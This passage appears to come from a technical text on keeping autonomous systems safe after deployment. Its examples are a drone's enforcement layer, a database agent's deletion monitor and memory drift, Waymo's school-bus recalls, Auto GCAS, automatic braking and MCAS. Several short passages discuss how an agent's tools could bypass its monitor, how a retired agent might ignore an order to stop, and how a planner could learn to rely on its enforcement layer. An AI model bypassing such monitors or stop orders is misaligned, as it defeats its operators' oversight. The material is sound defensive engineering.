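A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the assurance case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. One claim for the drone is that, without the enforcement layer, the planner would leave the airspace on at most one flight in 1,000. The indicator is therefore the number of interventions needed, including any the layer missed, and its threshold is 10 in 10,000 flights.

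The worse planner reaches 20. If the layer still has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault, the estimated breach rate rises from two flights in 100,000 to three. No drone has left its airspace that quarter, but the company knows it can no longer support the figure in its assurance case. Its managers should agree beforehand what to do when an indicator crosses its threshold, such as returning to the previous planner, because they may be reluctant to act once customers depend on the new one.

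### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits how many drones a bad update can affect and provides evidence about the new version. Without evidence about a new planner, the company cannot claim a breach rate below one in 100 flights, so the first 300 flights should take place where a breach would harm nobody.

If none of those flights needs correction, the 3/n rule puts the planner's failure rate below 1%, and the estimated breach rate falls to 11 in 100,000. After 3,000 flights without a needed correction, the estimated breach rate returns to two in 100,000. A planner as good as the old one, which needed two corrections per 10,000 flights, would have about a 45% chance of needing at least one correction during a 3,000-flight trial. One correction should therefore extend the trial to about 4,700 flights rather than end it.

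### Checking that the approval still applies

Some limits of an operational design domain are easy to monitor. The drone can compare the measured wind with its 8 m/s limit, and should start landing at perhaps 7 m/s so that it is down before the wind reaches 8. Unfamiliar surroundings are harder to detect. A program can measure how much a camera image differs from the images used to train a neural network, but the network may still handle an unusual image well or misread an ordinary one. The program is better used to slow the drone down than to certify that its perception is working.

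The drone can also change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose that a system should check whether it remains within the bounds under which it was certified. They call this self-certification, though they do not expect a system to recertify itself after leaving those bounds. While running, the system needs to consult a "safety model", which contains the assumptions and limits from certification, and a "self model", which describes its components and how each should behave.

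Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should supply 20 updates a second but supplies only 10. The system concludes that the sensor has malfunctioned, and it can tell the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to detect, and the system needs a description of plausible data to identify the fault. The paper presents an architecture without an experiment, so it contains no evidence of how many faults this approach would find.

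Suppose the inspection drone's satellite receiver drops from ten readings a second to five. The total delay can then reach 0.37 seconds, as it can when a reading is missing. The drone could limit its speed to 14.5 m/s, at which the intervention distance of 30 metres is still enough. It could also measure its braking every time it stops. A result below 5 m/s² would reveal a heavier camera that nobody had reported.

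### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how these two behaviours came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

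Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September. The first case it knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo identified this case through field monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause.

Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round the front of a stopped school bus, near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

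Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the software outside its normal release schedule, and installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. Its overall safety record could not have revealed the fault. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

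Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured the district that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is a slower rate than before, but the eight weeks between the two counts included the Christmas holidays.

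The violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped correctly in Austin at about 7:55 in the morning. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The district had asked Waymo not to operate at that time of day.

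In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The update may still have made violations less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate, because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and they do not have the number of bus encounters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March.

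The August fault arose because the driving software weighed a legal duty against another goal. A separate enforcement layer that held the car still while the stop arm was out would not have depended on the new predictions. But that layer would still have had to recognise the stop arm, and in January the car relied on a person to do that.

For two faults in 2026, Waymo instead narrowed the operational design domain until it had a remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. By 20 April the company had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to the cars again prioritising the wrong thing, in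 this case avoiding other freeway hazards. Such restrictions reduce exposure immediately, even if engineers have not yet found the whole cause. Pausing service in Austin during school-run hours would have had the same effect, but the cars would have been unavailable at busy times.

### Which changes reopen approval

A reviewer who checked Waymo's August release for changes to the school-bus rule might have found none, because the change was to prediction. Reviewers therefore have to ask which constraints use the output of the changed component, and repeat the tests for all of them. For the drone and the database agent, the answers might be:

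| Change | What it could undermine | Work before normal use |
|---|---|---|
| New flight planner | The estimate of how often the planner heads for the boundary | Staged release |
| New satellite receiver | The limits on position error and delay | Measure both beside buildings; recalculate the intervention distance |
| Smaller margin or different fallback | The proof for constraint A | New approval |
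| City with taller buildings | The limit on position error | New measurements there, then approval for that city |
| New language model in the agent | Evidence about how the agent interprets requests | Repeat the behavioural tests |
| New tool for the agent | The claim that every deletion passes through the monitor | Trace every route from the tool to the production data; new approval if one bypasses the monitor |

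Switching to the new language model does not require the deletion block to be approved again, because the database rejects unauthorised deletions regardless of which model issues them. If the agent's other permissions were granted based on tests of the old model, they need a new decision.

NHTSA's request to Waymo is also a useful template for a change history. For each relevant modification, NHTSA asked for the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and the vehicles that received it. It also asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version and whether the modified component was interchangeable with earlier ones. The last two details matter because a technician who replaces a damaged part with one from old stock can unknowingly undo a correction.

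### Evidence with an expiry date

Change control depends on someone declaring a change, and nobody declares one when an agent's memory alters its behaviour. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe several ways this happens. A summary written months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. The agent can also repeat a procedure it learned from one successful task in situations where the procedure no longer fits. They found that researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it.

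The company can give its evidence about the agent an expiry date and an owner. The approval might last 30 days or 1,000 sessions, whichever comes first, and adding a new tool would end it immediately. If the owner does not renew it in time, the agent automatically loses its permission to propose changes and can only read, so the expiry takes effect even if nobody acts.

To renew the evidence, testers need to know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. Richard and colleagues suggest running the same tasks repeatedly with the model, tools and starting memory fixed, then checking whether later behaviour falls outside the range seen in those runs. Testers can also vary only the memory, and include runs with no memory for comparison.

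Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent proposed a deletion in 4 of 100 standard requests at release. After a month it does so in 15 of them, but in only 4 when its memory is emptied. The memory is the likely cause. The testers can then remove groups of memories to find the ones responsible, perhaps a note that "unused" always means three years without a login. This is much easier if the agent recorded where each memory came from, which Richard and colleagues say deployed systems rarely do. Correcting the note may not be enough, since the agent may have copied it into later summaries.

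The block on unapproved deletions does not expire with this evidence, because it does not depend on what the agent remembers.

### Overrides and pressure to loosen rules

People sometimes need to override a constraint, as when a failing drone must cross a geofence to avoid a crowd. The log should record each override as it does an intervention, along with who made it, what information they had and why they made it. On 12 January, the assistant's one-word answer was enough to send Waymo's car past the bus. A safer design would keep the car stopped if its own sensors detected flashing red lights, until a second person agreed that it could move. This could delay the car unnecessarily by a few minutes, but it would reduce the risk of the car wrongly passing a bus and killing a child.

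Richard and colleagues point out that the approval rate rises both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. The rate alone therefore does not show whether people are supervising well. They advise recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. The company could also insert a few requests that Marsh should refuse, with the deletion disabled, and check whether she refuses them.

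Interruptions create pressure to loosen rules. Suppose the drone's customers complain about the 38 false stops a quarter, and a manager proposes moving the intervention distance from 30 metres to 25. A drone heading straight for the boundary at full speed could then stop 2 metres outside it, even before allowing for position error. The engineers can instead propose that the flight controller limit the speed to 13 m/s near the boundary. This reduces the required distance to 23.8 metres and preserves the safety margin, though flights take slightly longer.

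The person who decides on such a request should not be responsible for the number of inspections completed. If a temporary relaxation is justified, the software should restore the original limit automatically on a set date, because people are unlikely to ask for the limit to be restored once their work is no longer interrupted.

### Retirement

A retired software agent may leave behind passwords, scheduled tasks and access tokens that still work, and these are harder to notice than a retired drone in a storeroom. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. They add that unfinished commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, also outlast a session.

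The company should therefore stop giving the agent new work, then finish, cancel or reassign what it has started. Next, administrators should withdraw its permissions at the database, email system and broker, because the agent could ignore an instruction to stop using them. They should then try each old credential to confirm that it fails, and check that no scheduled task or other agent still depends on it.

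The company has to keep the system's records after retiring it. NHTSA's 2025 request covered incidents from the previous three years and software changes since March 2020, and a developer may have replaced the version involved in an incident many times before such a request arrives. The company should keep the intervention logs, change history, approvals and assurance case where the retired system's operators cannot alter them, along with the software needed to replay a flight or session.

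The company may have to delete personal data sooner. If a customer asks it to delete their data, it has to find copies in the agent's memory and in any summaries made from it, as well as in the original files. It can keep a record of when it deleted the data and on whose authority, without keeping the data itself.

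## Judging whether enforcement has made fielded systems safer

The drone company can use its logs to count how often the enforcement layer acted. To claim that the layer has made the drones safer, the company also has to estimate how many accidents would have happened without it.

The best records for studying this problem come from automatic protections in aircraft and cars. These mostly guard against human failures, such as a pilot fainting or a driver looking at a phone. A neural network may instead misjudge a whole class of situations, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to drones or robots, but the difficulties of measuring it will be much the same.

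### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path would barely clear the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would spoil their attacks. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog, and they would have good reason to do so if it often interrupted them.

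The system therefore acts late. Its first save came during a steep dive to fire at a ground target, when it took over "at the very last possible second", an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Acting so late leaves little room for error, but it also makes the saves more convincing as evidence that the system prevented a crash, because a pilot who has not pulled up by then has almost no time left to do so.

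Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, probably because it is an older source. Both organisations helped develop the system. It addresses the main danger to F-16 pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of their deaths and 26% of F-16 losses, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

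The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. Twelve saves are too few to support that figure, since even 12 successes without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. The tallies also leave out crashes of aircraft that had the system, unnecessary activations, and hours flown. False interventions are easier to overlook than missed ones, because a miss leaves wreckage and leads to an investigation, while a false intervention may lead only to a pilot's complaint. Engineers did learn of some problems, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still checking fixes for faults that had appeared in the field after the system entered service.

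The count of saves would also rise if pilots came to rely on the system and dived lower. Comparing ground collisions per 100,000 flight hours in aircraft with and without Auto GCAS would be a better measure, because it would include the effect of any such change in flying. The existing record is good evidence that the system has prevented crashes, particularly when the pilot was unconscious, but not of what share of crashes it prevents.

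### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not. Researchers can compare the millions of cars that have it with the millions that do not. But the cars with automatic braking are newer, and their owners may drive more or less than other people, so a simple count of crashes would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of automatic braking.

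The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The study had no data on how far each car had travelled, so it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a rough measure of how much the car was on the road, assuming that a car's own automatic brakes do not affect how often this happens.

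| | Hit the vehicle in front | Another vehicle hit them from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with automatic braking. After the researchers adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit, model year and other factors, the reduction was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. So part of the raw difference had other causes, such as newer cars crashing less anyway.

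The comparison assumes that automatic braking doesn't change how often cars are hit from behind. If the brakes often stopped cars without warning, more drivers would run into them. That would be a harm in itself, and the extra comparison crashes would make the brakes look more effective than they are. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this assumption with mileage records for a small SUV and a pickup from each of nine manufacturers. Cars with automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 50% less often per mile than cars without it, close to the 48% reduction estimated from comparison crashes for the same cars.

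Other vehicles also hit them from behind 6% less often per mile (confidence interval 1% to 10%). A more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero, so the brakes may have made no difference. Neither calculation suggested that the brakes caused more rear-end collisions than they prevented. The researchers could not match the mileage to drivers' age or sex, so some of the 6% might be explained by more careful people buying these vehicles, rather than by the brakes.

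A study of pickups by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, used yet another comparison. It found 43% fewer rear-end crashes per registered vehicle year, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. Its agreement with PARTS's results matters because car makers have a say in PARTS's work. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US government pays for the studies and the non-profit MITRE does the analysis, but the partners decide by consensus what to study.

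The benefit varies greatly with the type of crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives these estimates:

| System and crash type | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, all crashes into the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
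| The same, with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian braking, injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Lane departure warning only, single cars leaving the road | 2% | −0.5% to 4.7% |
| Lane departure warning with brief automatic steering, single cars leaving the road | 5% | 3.1% to 7.4% |

The smaller effect on the worst crashes may be due to high speeds and impaired drivers. Pedestrian braking prevents only about one injury crash in twelve. In 2024 the head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said its research showed that such systems did not perform well in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024).

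The lane systems allow a rough comparison between monitoring and enforcement. A warning alone made no clear difference, while a warning with automatic steering did. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and many drivers switch lane-keeping systems off. The study does not allow the same comparison for emergency braking, because every car with automatic brakes also had a collision warning. The 49% is therefore the combined effect of the warning and the brakes, and some of it may come from drivers who heard the warning and braked in time.

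Automatic braking also helps less when the vehicle in front is a motorcycle, bus or large truck, and when the car itself is a full-size pickup. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found signs of weaker performance on curves and winter roads. Before adjustment for other factors, the reduction was about 58% on dry roads, 25% on snow or slush and 22% on ice or frost. Tyres grip less on ice and sensors may work less well in winter, but the data can't separate these causes. PARTS's earlier estimates also differed by driver age, at 52% for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 or over. Older drivers might face more situations the brakes handle badly, such as another car changing lanes in front of them, but nobody has tested this explanation.

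The studies record whether a car left the factory with the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so they measure the effect of fitting automatic brakes even when some drivers turn them off. They also capture some changes in driving. If people with automatic brakes followed other cars more closely and hit more of them, the 49% would already reflect this. If they drove faster everywhere and had more crashes of both kinds, comparing the two would hide part of the harm. The mileage study is somewhat reassuring, because other vehicles did not hit these cars more often per mile.

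### The US braking rule

In 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles from September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out the rule's requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and night. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

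Most recent models in PARTS's data already have automatic braking, so the rule would mainly improve those systems. Car makers object that it would frustrate drivers and raise prices, and their trade association has challenged it in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025. The objection about frustration has some basis in physics. Stopping from 62 mph at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres, and from that far away it is harder to tell whether a slow car is about to turn off. A system that must always stop in time has to brake in some cases before this is clear, which risks more unnecessary braking.

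In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031. Its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In early December the delay was still a proposal, and the 2029 deadline remained in force.

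PARTS's results are consistent with slow progress. The reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front rose from 46% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for those of 2021 to 2023, and pedestrian braking showed no statistically significant improvement. But the crash data end in September 2023, so they don't cover the newest systems. Later studies will also have more trouble finding cars without automatic brakes to use as a comparison group. So few cars from 2020 onwards lack them that PARTS already has to apply a correction.

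### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air too steeply (a high angle of attack), MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without a command from the pilots.

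On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, and on 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The system Boeing first designed was much weaker. Daniels (2020), a software safety engineer, describes two changes during development:

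| | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| What activated MCAS | A high angle of attack and a high g-force | A high angle of attack alone |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Without the g-force condition, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing made the changes after test flights showed that the aircraft handled less predictably just before a stall than the company wanted, according to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*. The changes did not trigger another safety assessment because they did not affect what was considered the most critical phase of flight.

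The larger movement made the aircraft more dependent on its pilots. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it reached the original limit after 2.2 seconds and would have stopped there even if the pilots did nothing. Reaching the new limit took 9.3 seconds. The safety argument relied on the pilots responding correctly within four seconds, when the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Two full activations without enough correction would move the stabiliser 5 degrees.

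Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major", one level below "hazardous", according to the final report on the Lion Air crash, cited in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). Aviation guidance allows major failures about 100 times as often as hazardous ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed. The panel also concluded that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

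The architecture and the life-cycle controls therefore both failed. A monitor that compared the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could have blocked MCAS when they disagreed, even if the hazard assessment was out of date. A new assessment at the approval gate could have exposed the reliance on one sensor before the aircraft carried passengers. Boeing's redesign uses both sensors, and the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the movement as separate safety issues. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) reports that Boeing also had to write a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together.

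The 737 MAX had carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash. A tally like the one for Auto GCAS would not have revealed the danger, because it counts only the accidents a system prevents, and MCAS caused accidents of a kind that would not have happened without it.

### Questions for the drone company

Suppose the drone company advertises that its enforcement layer prevented 160 airspace breaches last year. A customer should ask how the company counted them. Only two of the layer's 40 interventions in a normal quarter were needed, so over the year it would have prevented about eight breaches and interrupted 152 flights unnecessarily.

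The customer should then ask what the company is comparing the drones with. If the drones had lacked the layer and nobody had stepped in, there would have been about eight more breaches. A watchful pilot with a geo-awareness warning might have prevented some of them, so the layer's advantage over that cheaper arrangement could be smaller. Car researchers could study vehicles without automatic brakes on the same roads, but a company that fits the layer to every drone has no such comparison group. It can still test improvements fairly, for example by installing a new safety filter on half its drones, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves over the same months.

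The company has to look beyond airspace breaches to find harm caused by the layer itself. A drone that brakes to a hover and waits for its pilot may later run short of battery and come down in a car park. The intervention log would still record a success, because the drone never crossed the boundary. The company should check every accident and forced landing for an intervention earlier in the flight, and ask whether it would have happened without that intervention.

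Operators may also change how they fly. If they trust the layer and plan twice as many routes close to the boundary, the layer might prevent 16 breaches a year instead of eight. It would look twice as useful, but the drones would also have twice as many chances to breach the boundary if it failed. The company would miss this if it measured only breaches per approach to the boundary, so it should also measure breaches per flight.

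The planner could also adapt to the enforcement layer. If engineers retrain it on flights in which the layer corrected its mistakes, it may learn that flying at the boundary has no bad consequences. They should count each correction as a failure during training, and test every retrained planner in simulation with the layer switched off.
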